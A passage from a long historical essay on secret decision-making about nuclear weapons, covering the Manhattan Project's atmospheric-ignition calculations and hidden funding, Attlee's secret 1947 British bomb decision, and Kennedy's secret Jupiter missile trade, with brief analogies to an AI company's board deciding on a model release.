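The question of whether the bomb could set fire to the atmosphere seems to have stayed among people working on the bomb or supervising it. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the supervisors, watched the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people near him had joked about a few minutes earlier. No record has surfaced of anyone asking President Roosevelt, or Truman after him, whether the risk was acceptable.

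Adolf Hitler heard a version of the problem. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop, and had not got a clear answer. Nautilus recounts that Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of ruling a glowing star, and that he sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Germany gave up on a bomb for other reasons, mainly that its scientists doubted they could finish one in time.

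### Why the air does not burn

A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The losses come mostly from electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and these X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists therefore had to compare the rates of gain and loss at every temperature. They called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the "safety factor". As long as it stays above 1, the fire goes out.

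To estimate the energy gained, they considered two nitrogen nuclei that fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used deliberately pessimistic guesses. In one version of the calculation, nuclei fused whenever they touched, while another allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart.

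Even on the pessimistic assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains. But the safety factor falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. The physicists called this "disquieting" in a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could heat much air to that temperature. The test bomb released about 20 kilotons of energy, or 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus carries about 15 MeV, even if one ignores the electrons, so the whole explosion could heat at most

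5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 15 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ nuclei.

A cubic metre of air contains about 5 × 10²⁵ nuclei, so all the energy of the bomb would have heated only about two thirds of a cubic metre to the dangerous temperature. The physicists thought that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to be a threat. They thought that even in a fireball that large, the reaction would stop because the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light.

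This version of the argument comes from LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Los Alamos issued it in August 1946, thirteen months after the test, though popular accounts often treat it as the calculation that cleared the test. The government kept it classified until 1973. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it has never been released, so historians can only assume that the wartime reasoning was similar. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that the much larger hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast.

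Before the test, secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame helped to confirm how fast the fireball would lose energy, according to Wiescher. But the fusion rate remained a guess until the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured it with a purpose-built accelerator. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in LA-602. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, what they were for.

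The physicists were right by a wide margin. A 1979 study at the Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in both the air and the oceans. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident than their result justified. They acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote this after the test, too late for people who might have wanted to know beforehand to object.

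### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk, three in a million, may never have been a scientific estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Compton had decided to stop the project unless calculations put the chance of destroying the world below that figure, which they supposedly did. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, writing that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

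The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. The method in LA-602 gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which isn't a probability. Compton may still have had a similar figure in mind as the highest risk he would accept, and Kent thinks it would be interesting to know whether people today would accept it.

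About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A chance of three in a million of killing all of them comes to

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 6,900 expected deaths.

The 6,900 expected deaths are about a twentieth of the 150,000 or more people the two bombs killed in Japan. A wartime leader who believed the bomb would end the war sooner could have accepted that number without much hesitation. But part of the risk fell on people in neutral countries, who had little to gain from an American victory and no say in the matter. The figure also leaves out everyone not yet born. If another 100 billion people would otherwise have lived, the same odds would mean a further 300,000 expected lives lost.

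A bigger problem is that the argument might have contained a mistake. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand of a serious error in the physics and, if there was one, the bomb had one chance in a hundred of igniting the air. The combined risk would be one in 100,000, or 23,000 expected deaths, more than three times the supposed threshold. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a limit as strict as Compton's would have required great confidence in the people who did the calculation, as well as in their answer.

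Bethe would have replied that the relevant physics was simple and well understood, and events support him. But in 1946, LA-602 still called for more research.

### The money Congress didn't know it was spending

Almost no elected politician could have questioned the physicists, because so few knew about the bomb project. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson explains how officials funded it. At first they diverted money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as funding the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944, fearing that Germany was ahead, they wanted much more and asked for about $800 million, roughly $12 billion in today's money.

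Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, went to Congress with Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. General George Marshall joined them for the House meeting and made a great impression. They told only seven or eight lawmakers about the atomic bomb, and asked them to hide its funding in a military spending bill and discourage debate about it. One of the senators, Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission. Another was phoned an hour before his meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

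The money went into the bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it. The secret nearly came out when one of the lawmakers told a reporter. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, took the reporter aside and told him that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter wrote nothing about it.

Two other members of Congress came close to finding out. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste. The army would not let him visit Oak Ridge, where it was producing uranium for the bomb, but he kept asking until he got a visit in 1945. Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, also became suspicious, but he dropped the matter when Stimson asked him to trust the War Department. About two years later, Roosevelt died,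 Truman became president, and Stimson told him about the bomb.

Joseph Stalin had known about the project for years by then. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, was also passing secrets to the Soviets. The Soviet government therefore knew more about the weapon than almost all of the 531 members of the Congress that funded it.

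The spies worked inside the laboratory and didn't need leaks from Congress, which weakens the claim that the secrecy was necessary to keep the bomb from future rivals. This doesn't prove that the officials should have told everyone in Congress. Germany and Japan apparently never learned much about the project, and 531 politicians would have been more likely than eight to let something slip.

Nothing in Edmondson's account suggests that the lawmakers heard about the danger to the atmosphere. Their power to refuse the money was a real check on the project, but they had no scientists of their own and knew only what Stimson and his colleagues chose to tell them.

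### Objections that stopped on the way up

The scientists argued much more about how to use the bomb than about whether it would ignite the air. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. The physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton formed its Scientific Panel. On 31 May the committee favoured using the bomb on Japan without warning.

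Some of Compton's staff in Chicago disagreed. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed first showing the weapon to the world in an uninhabited place. They warned that a surprise attack would damage the chances of an international agreement to control such weapons. James Franck, who led the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. The Nuclear Museum adds that Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb would probably save, and that Stimson may never have read the report.

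In partial answer to the objection, the Scientific Panel considered a demonstration and concluded that no technical display was likely to make Japan surrender. But Nuclear Museum's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee confirmed that the target should be a war plant surrounded by other buildings and that there should be no warning. It weakened the panel's advice about allies, proposing that Truman only mention that the United States had a new kind of weapon. One member, the Navy official Ralph Bard, had second thoughts within days and wrote a memorandum asking that Japan be given some warning.

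The physicist Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July, the day after the test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels and gave it to Compton. It reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. An official there filed it, and Truman never saw it.

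Compton attached a critical note to the Chicago group's proposal and then sat on the panel that considered it. The petition also had to pass through him. He seems to have acted openly and passed everything on, but when objectors can reach the people in charge only through someone who disagrees with them, even an honest intermediary will weaken their case. Groves had a much more obvious interest in delaying the petition, since he had spent three years and a fortune on the bomb.

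A better way to reach Truman might not have helped the objectors change the decision. Stimson and the Scientific Panel had considered a demonstration and had reasons to reject it, including the chance that the bomb would fail in front of an audience. Still, the objectors had earned a hearing from Truman, who was supposed to make the decision.

### Did Truman understand what he was approving?

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) that Truman barely decided anything. In his view, Truman inherited a project that was proceeding without presidential direction, and probably believed until after the attack that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city full of civilians. Truman also seems to have had no warning of the second bomb, on Nagasaki.

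Wellerstein traces the mistake to a dispute about Kyoto. Military planners had put this former capital of a million people at the top of their target list. Stimson wanted to spare it, and raised the matter with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany in July 1945. According to Ross's summary of the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Truman took it as a choice between a city and a military site. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the bomb would hit soldiers and sailors, not women and children.

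Other documents support the same conclusion. A draft of Truman's speech after the bombing of Hiroshima described the city as purely a military base. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reports that Stimson's notes of his briefings never mention him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement prepared for Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. He told a cabinet member that he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

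The official paperwork doesn't show Truman making the decision either. According to Malloy's *Four Days in May*, the nearest thing to a presidential order was a directive of 25 July from the acting army chief of staff, which Stimson personally approved. At Potsdam, Truman did write "Suggestions approved" on a message from Stimson, but Not Even Past points out that the message was about a press release. One well-known biography nonetheless presents this as the moment of decision.

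Much of Wellerstein's case depends on what the documents leave out, and other historians are most likely to resist it there. Most of them assume that Truman saw the final strike order. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman did, but he accepts that some of Truman's conversations must have gone unrecorded. Peter Kuznick, writing before Wellerstein's book, takes the older view that Truman was fully responsible, and he notes that Hiroshima did have some military importance as an army headquarters. According to Shermer (2026), in *Götterdämmerung in Japan*, James M. Scott's *Empire of Ashes* also treats the bombing as Truman's own decision and the least terrible one open to him.

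Truman also had good reason to know better. In June, Stimson had told him he feared the air force would leave no Japanese city intact enough to show what the new weapon could do, and Truman had laughed and said he understood. James Byrnes, his personal representative on the Interim Committee, had heard the whole discussion of targets. Truman may have misunderstood because his advisers gave him a misleading picture or because he preferred not to ask. The diary entry makes a misunderstanding more likely than a lie, since he had little reason to lie in private, although politicians sometimes write diaries for posterity. In the review *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a retired CIA officer, finds the argument strong and calls Truman's assent to the target list "deciding without actually choosing".

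If Wellerstein is even partly right, secrecy did damage inside the small group as well as outside it. Roosevelt had told Truman, his vice-president, nothing about the bomb, so Truman had to learn about it in a few weeks from the people who had built it and planned its use. He couldn't show the target list to an independent expert or read about the plan for Hiroshima in a newspaper. His advisers could have left him uninformed without meaning to deceive him. Wellerstein thinks Stimson and Marshall wouldn't have supposed that the president wanted or needed to see the order.

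The seven directors would be in the same position if they approved releasing a model that management had described to them only as having "limited biological capabilities".

### The six tests

The project comes closest to meeting the requirement of necessity. In 1942 the news that leading American physicists thought a bomb possible would have been useful to Germany, and asking the public about the risk of igniting the atmosphere would have revealed it. The justification weakened when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the bomb test. The project's leaders don't seem to have believed that Japan was building a bomb, and the Soviet Union already had spies at Los Alamos. Compton had weighed the danger against Nazi rule, which was no longer the alternative. By then the scientists thought their calculations had settled the question, and there is no sign that anyone reopened it.

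**Authorisation.** Roosevelt was an elected president in wartime, and congressional leaders agreed to hide the project's funding. But Congress as a whole had never agreed that a president could conceal such a project from it, and eight members couldn't agree on behalf of the rest. Voters couldn't object because almost no one else knew about the project. Even a full vote of Congress would not have given the United States the right to risk the lives of people in other countries.

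The ignition question had no outside check before the first test. Bethe checked Teller's work well, but both men were building the bomb. The first known challenge from an outsider came in early 1946, when the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman asked whether the coming underwater tests might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". His letter reached Groves and may have prompted LA-602. The project could have asked a few trusted outside physicists to raise similar challenges before the first test, with little risk to secrecy.

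The group handled dissent well on the physics. Teller warned that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Bethe doubted it, and Oppenheimer took the concern to Compton instead of suppressing it. But the group handled dissent over the use of the bomb badly, because the scientists known to object were in Chicago while the committee met in Washington.

**Record and expiry.** The project fails this test almost completely. The lawmakers who knew about the money tried to keep it out of their papers, the 1943 ignition report is not publicly available, and nobody set a date for releasing any of this information. LA-602 stayed secret for 27 years although its main finding was reassuring. This is why people still argue about whether Compton's threshold existed. A signed, dated page from July 1945 stating the risk and who had accepted it would have answered the question.

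Truman could have removed Groves or Stimson at any time, and voters could have removed Truman in 1948. On 10 August 1945 he stopped further atomic attacks, in time to prevent a third bombing, and after the war he resisted attempts to put atomic weapons under military control. But these powers could not have helped if the scientists had been wrong and the test had ignited the atmosphere.

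## Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb, 1947

In January 1947 the Labour prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers authorised work on a British atomic bomb. Britain was at peace, and their government had won a large majority at the last election. The six ministers did not tell Parliament or most of the cabinet. It is not clear that winning an election entitled them to keep such a large secret.

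Even as Winston Churchill's deputy in the wartime coalition, Attlee himself hadn't known that the American atomic bomb, which British scientists were helping to build, was nearly ready. In March 1944 the minister responsible for the project suggested telling the ministers in charge of the armed forces about it. Churchill replied, "I do not agree", as the historian Peter Hennessy recounts in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

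### Two committees

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Attlee set up a small committee of ministers, code-named GEN 75, to handle atomic policy. It did not report its discussions to the full cabinet. Attlee told its members that humanity's future now rested with the British and American governments to a degree it never had before, and that if an enemy dropped an atomic bomb on London, Britain should reply by dropping one on another large city. In December the committee ordered a reactor to make plutonium, although it had not yet decided to build a bomb.

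The following August the US Congress banned sharing nuclear information, even with allies, so Britain would have to work alone. On 25 October 1946 GEN 75 considered a uranium-235 plant that would cost £30–40 million over five years. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the finance minister, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that a country recovering from war could not afford it.

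The plant's opponents had almost won the argument when the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. He complained about how the American Secretary of State had just spoken to him, and said that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The committee approved the plant. Bevin's remark isn't in the minutes, but Michael Perrin, an official who was in the room, described the scene to the BBC in 1982.

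History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test* describes Dalton and Cripps as opposing a British bomb. Strictly speaking, they objected to the cost of one plant, but anyone planning a bomb could expect them to object to the bomb's cost too.

On 8 January 1947 a new committee, GEN 163, met for the only time. Attlee, Bevin and four others agreed that "research and development work on atomic weapons should be undertaken", in the utmost secrecy. Dalton and Cripps were not there. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's own historians, says it was "no coincidence" that spending ministers were absent, since those present knew the country could not afford the project.

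The same historians call the decision essential. They argue that a bomb would take about five years to build, so ministers who wanted one in the early 1950s could not wait. This is a reasonable argument for deciding early, but it hardly explains why the finance minister was not invited. GEN 75 had been discussing atomic policy for 17 months, and another meeting with him present would have added little delay to a five-year project.

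### What Parliament heard

Parliament got its first official hint of the decision 16 months later. On 12 May 1948 a Labour backbencher, George Jeger, asked whether the Minister of Defence, A. V. Alexander, was satisfied with progress on modern weapons. Alexander replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When Jeger asked for more detail, Alexander said that giving it would not be in the public interest. The exchange takes up a few lines of Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament.

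Britain's bomb was now a shallow secret, since anyone who read the 1948 answer knew that the programme existed. But knowing this did not help MPs to learn more. When Emrys Hughes, another Labour backbencher, asked in July 1949 what the government planned to spend on the bomb, Alexander said he had nothing to add and sent him a copy of the answer (Hansard, 1949).

Churchill returned to power in October 1951, and in December officials explained to him how Attlee's governments had hidden the bomb's cost from Parliament. Those governments had spent about £100 million without identifying its purpose in the estimates, the annual spending plans that Parliament approves. Hennessy describes Churchill as amazed.

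Churchill used the discovery against Labour in a House of Commons debate in February 1952. He said he had not known that Labour had built a plant to produce atomic bombs regularly, and accused the party of hiding "this vast operation and its finances" without even a vote on the principle. Time's *Great Britain Tory Triumph* also reports Attlee's protest that he had always kept Churchill informed. Churchill was fighting off a motion of censure, so he had reason to exaggerate his surprise, but he had privately asked his officials about the money two months earlier.

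Churchill did not reform the system, however. That October, Hughes asked how he would give Parliament more control over atomic spending. Churchill said he was content "to be guided by the precedent created by the previous Government", according to Hansard (1952). Another Conservative pointed out that the current year's estimates contained exactly £100 million, which any MP could have looked up. That figure covered only one year under Churchill, so it doesn't show that MPs could have found the earlier spending. By 1956 his party was refusing to say what it had spent on nuclear weapons since 1951. Hughes reminded ministers of Churchill's attack on Labour, but Hansard (1956) records no figure in reply.

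### How secrecy removes the people who disagree

Anyone organising a secret decision has good reason to keep the group small, and so has to choose whom to leave out. Opponents are the natural choice, because people who expect to lose an argument have the most to gain from a leak. Even an organiser who is thinking only about security can therefore end up with a group of supporters.

Suppose the seven directors of the AI company meet again to decide whether to release their dangerous model after all. Four oppose release and three support it. The chair is worried about leaks, so she gives the decision to a committee of five, leaving out the two directors she trusts least, both of whom oppose release. The committee votes three to two for release, even though no director has changed their mind and most of the board is still opposed. The minutes will accurately record a properly conducted vote.

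Attlee's choice of ministers is harder to explain by security alone. GEN 75 had seven members and GEN 163 had six, so the group barely shrank. He left out three ministers who already knew about the atomic programme, including Dalton and Cripps, and brought in two who had not been on GEN 75. One was Alexander, who had an obvious claim to a seat as Minister of Defence. But Dalton, as Chancellor, had at least as good a claim, because the government was about to spend money it didn't have. Attlee put Dalton and Cripps on a new standing committee for atomic energy in February, a month after the decision.

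Their presence might well have made no difference, since Bevin had already beaten them once. But because the six ministers expected no opponent in the room, they did not need to prepare an answer on cost.

Attlee's motive for secrecy persisted after he left office. Sir Michael Quinlan, who had been the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, writes in his *Introduction* to a collection of the official papers that governments restricted access to nuclear papers mainly to keep information from the Soviet Union. But he adds that Labour governments also wanted to avoid exposing the policy to senior cabinet members who were deeply opposed to it. Quinlan thought much of the secrecy was justified, which gives this admission more weight.

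### In defence of the ministers

British governments make most of their decisions in cabinet committees. The prime minister chooses the members, and their decisions bind the whole cabinet. GEN 163 was unusually secret, but it was a committee of elected politicians using an ordinary power. The six also left a proper record. The British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* lists the minutes of both committees, the note that Attlee's most senior official sent him the day before the decision, and Churchill's later correspondence about the hidden money, all now in the National Archives.

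The policy was also not much of a surprise. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the Commons that he took it as "already agreed" that Britain should make atomic bombs, and no one challenged him. A government might fairly have concluded that Parliament didn't object, but silence after a remark by someone outside the government is weak evidence of consent, and MPs can't have consented to a cost that nobody had mentioned. Even Churchill was apparently astonished by how much Labour had built.

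Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, counted 150 occasions on which Parliament referred to atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, and argues that its questions limited what ministers could do. Historians used to think that Parliament took little interest. Margaret Gowing, who wrote the official history of the project, held that it had no say in atomic matters and little curiosity about them. Roitto's study makes the government look more accountable than Gowing's account does, but it ends in August 1946, five months before GEN 163 met.

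Active MPs were not necessarily well informed. In October 1945 one of them, Captain Blackburn, told the Commons that members could be responsible for atomic policy only if they had "knowledge of the essential facts" (Hansard, 1945). Five months later, an MP complained that he couldn't say whether the government's plans were adequate because it had never made a full statement of them (Hansard, 1946). Roitto's evidence can therefore also support the critics, because the government was withholding facts from a Parliament that kept asking for them.

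Some answers were misleading even if true. In December 1946 an MP asked whether the government intended to seek a ban on using the atomic bomb. The National Archives' *H bomb* reproduces the reply officials prepared, "Yes Sir". Attlee did want international control of atomic weapons, so the reply need not have been a lie. But someone who heard it would hardly have guessed that he was five weeks away from authorising a British bomb.

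Perhaps the best defence of the secrecy is that an open vote would probably have gone the same way. Churchill said in 1952 that the Conservatives would certainly have supported the government. If he was right, Attlee could have won in Parliament even if part of his own party had rebelled, and the secrecy did more to spare Labour an embarrassing split than to protect Britain from its enemies.

### Did the first decision bind later governments?

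Every British government since Attlee's has kept nuclear weapons, and some have been secretive about improving them. The best example is Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on British submarines. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow that might stop these missiles, and Chevaline was meant to get the warheads past those defences.

In October 1973 the Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, approved the project with three other ministers. Labour won power a few months later and inherited it. Labour's manifesto for the October 1974 election renounced any move towards "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". In November the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, told his cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap" and would not involve new missiles. Some ministers dissented, but the cabinet agreed.

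Officials had put the cost of Chevaline at about £170 million over ten years. By 1977 the estimate had risen to £810 million, partly because of inflation. Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, decided with a small group of ministers to continue the project. Parliament heard about it only in 1980, from the Conservative defence minister Francis Pym.

Quinlan offers a respectable reason for the delay. The project was technically difficult and might have failed, and if Britain had announced it and then abandoned it, the Soviet Union would have known that the missiles might not reach Moscow. But he also says that ministers clearly wanted to keep their opponents in the cabinet from looking too closely. Either motive would have led ministers to keep quiet, so an outsider could not tell which one explained their silence.

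Later governments decided more openly than GEN 163 had, and they kept the bomb too. In 1954 a committee under Churchill authorised a hydrogen bomb before the full cabinet had discussed it. The cabinet meeting on 7 July broke up in disarray, with some ministers complaining that nobody had consulted them. The next day they debated the bomb's cost and morality, and by the end of the month they had approved it. The government told the public the following February. Labour's 1964 manifesto ridiculed Polaris, but the party kept it after winning the election. Denis Healey, then defence minister, explained that the Cuban missile crisis was recent, the Soviet leader had just fallen and China had just tested a bomb.

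Hennessy (2016), in *Upgrading Britain's nuclear deterrent*, calls this way of thinking "the doctrine of unripe time", because the moment to disarm never seems to have arrived. It works without secrecy, but only once a country has a bomb, so the first decision mattered a great deal. David Young, a former defence official, told a British Academy discussion in 2007 that a country which gives up its nuclear weapons "can never afford to start again". The public missed the 1947 debate, the only one in which supporters had to explain why a nearly bankrupt country without a bomb should build one. Once it existed, opponents had to explain why Britain should give it up for ever, which is much harder.

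The secrecy probably did more to preserve the habit of deciding in small groups than to preserve the weapon. John Nott, a minister under Margaret Thatcher, said in the same discussion that in 1980 she took about 30 seconds at the end of a meeting to tell the cabinet she had decided to buy Trident, the replacement for Polaris. When he became defence minister, he insisted on briefing the whole cabinet about a later version of Trident, and he came to think the secrecy had been "completely unnecessary".

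### The six tests

Necessity justified hiding the bomb's design but gives little support for hiding the decision to build it. In January 1950 President Truman decided that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb and announced it the same day, without revealing how to make one. Attlee had a better reason for secrecy in 1947, because he still hoped for American cooperation and Washington disliked the idea of a nuclear plant in Britain. But the Americans already regarded Britain as the next country likely to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union had been receiving atomic secrets from British spies, including Klaus Fuchs.

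The six ministers had stronger authorisation than the Americans had during the war, because they held office through Parliament and used a recognised type of committee. But their authorisation was still inadequate, because Parliament had never agreed that ministers could hide a weapons programme of this size, and it approved the money without knowing what it was for. There was also no outside check, although MPs could in theory have refused the funds. The finance minister might have served as a partial check from inside the government, but he wasn't invited.

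The decision most clearly fails the test of dissent. Dalton and Cripps had objected in October, and GEN 75 had also received a paper against a British bomb from the physicist Patrick Blackett, whose ideas the Foreign Office called "dangerous and misleading rubbish". So Attlee knew who the objectors were, and none of them was at the meeting where ministers decided to build the bomb.

The record is the best part of the case, although Britain releases little material on nuclear weapons in under 30 years, and the minutes left out Bevin's most revealing remark.

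Voters did not know about the hidden £100 million when they removed Attlee's ministers in the 1951 election. The election kept Attlee's group from becoming entrenched, but the group's policy survived. Churchill could have cancelled the bomb. Instead, he approved the first test two days after officials explained the hidden money to him.

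## The secret missile trade of the Cuban crisis, 1962

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy made the Soviet Union a secret promise that helped to end a crisis that could have become a nuclear war. He hid it from Congress, his allies and most of his advisers. This is perhaps the strongest historical case for secrecy, because Kennedy thought he had only a day or two, and some of the people he did not tell might have ruined the agreement. Attlee's ministers had years to tell Parliament about their bomb.

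The crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, was a Soviet ally. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery and ordered a naval blockade of the island. The United States had similar missiles, called Jupiters, close to the Soviet Union. Fifteen had become operational in Turkey that March, and there were more in Italy. Kennedy had told his military chiefs that attacking Cuba might lead to nuclear strikes on American cities, with 80 to 100 million casualties.

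Kennedy's main advisory group was ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. According to Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he taped its meetings without anyone else there knowing, except possibly his brother Robert, the Attorney General. Historians can therefore compare what the advisers said at the time with what they claimed afterwards.

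### Saturday 27 October

On Friday evening the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Later that day a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, which increased the pressure on Kennedy to attack.

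Kennedy wanted to accept the trade, and almost all his advisers opposed it. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, describes the argument from the tapes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. Kennedy said any rational person would think it "a very fair trade", and it would be hard to justify a war fought to keep missiles of little military use. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned the allies would see it as a betrayal. Kennedy thought they would regret their firmness once the fighting started, because "we all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow". He finally agreed to send a letter accepting Khrushchev's first offer, though he doubted it would work.

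After the late-afternoon meeting, Kennedy invited eight advisers into the Oval Office. His brother was about to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Kennedy asked them what his brother should say. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, suggested saying there could be no public bargain over Turkey, but the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The group quickly agreed. They also agreed "without hesitation" to tell nobody outside the room, Bundy recalls in a passage from his 1988 memoir reproduced by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

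Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone that evening. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) records Kennedy's warning that fighting over Cuba could grow into a war that killed millions of Americans and Russians. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy answered that the president could withdraw the missiles in four or five months but could say nothing about it in public. He explained that NATO had formally approved the bases and that a one-sided announcement would "seriously tear apart NATO". He asked for a reply the next day. Bundy adds that Robert Kennedy was instructed to say that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it.

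Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on Sunday. He also sent Kennedy a private letter confirming the trade, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported Robert Kennedy's explanation that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". The Soviet government therefore had only Robert Kennedy's word, though it had some protection because it could have embarrassed the president by revealing the promise if he broke it.

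### The people who weren't told

Only nine Americans knew about the trade, according to William Burr and Leopoldo Nuti's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Portside, 2023): the two Kennedys, Bundy, Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, the diplomats George Ball and Llewellyn Thompson, and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. The rest of ExComm, including the head of the CIA and Vice President Lyndon Johnson, did not know. Neither did Congress, NATO, or the governments of Turkey and Italy, which had signed agreements to host the missiles.

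Khrushchev also kept the secret from his allies. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader that he had dropped the demand about Turkey, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Castro, whose country would have been the first battlefield, learned of the trade in Moscow the following spring, when Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned it.

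In Pozen's terms, the secret was shallower than this list suggests. Everyone knew that Khrushchev had asked for a trade, so anyone could suspect that he had got one. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost every Italian leader he met assumed there had been an agreement. But they could not prove it, and when Italy's prime minister raised the possibility with Kennedy and McNamara, both denied it.

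### Would openness have wrecked the deal?

The main argument for secrecy was the effect an open trade would have on allies. Turkish officials had called the removal of the Jupiters "absolutely anathema", and Ball told ExComm that his department had not raised the question with Turkey for fear of a "disastrous Turkish reaction", according to the JFK Library. Other NATO members might have concluded that the United States would give up their defences whenever it came under threat. An open trade also carried a domestic risk, because congressional elections were ten days away and Kennedy's opponents would have called it surrender.

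Khrushchev would probably have preferred an open trade, since he had asked for one in public and now had to look as if he had backed down. But the private promise gave him something to tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership, and Sorensen later said this was part of its purpose.

Kennedy did not rule out an open trade. He asked Rusk to prepare a fallback in which Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, would get the UN Secretary-General to propose the exchange publicly. Kennedy could then have accepted what looked like a neutral plan. Khrushchev's announcement made the fallback unnecessary, and Rusk kept it secret for more than 25 years. Working from documents released earlier, Bernstein could not tell in *Cuban Missile Crisis* what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat. If Rusk's account is right, Kennedy was at least preparing to trade openly, which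 he seems to have considered worse than a secret trade but much better than a war.

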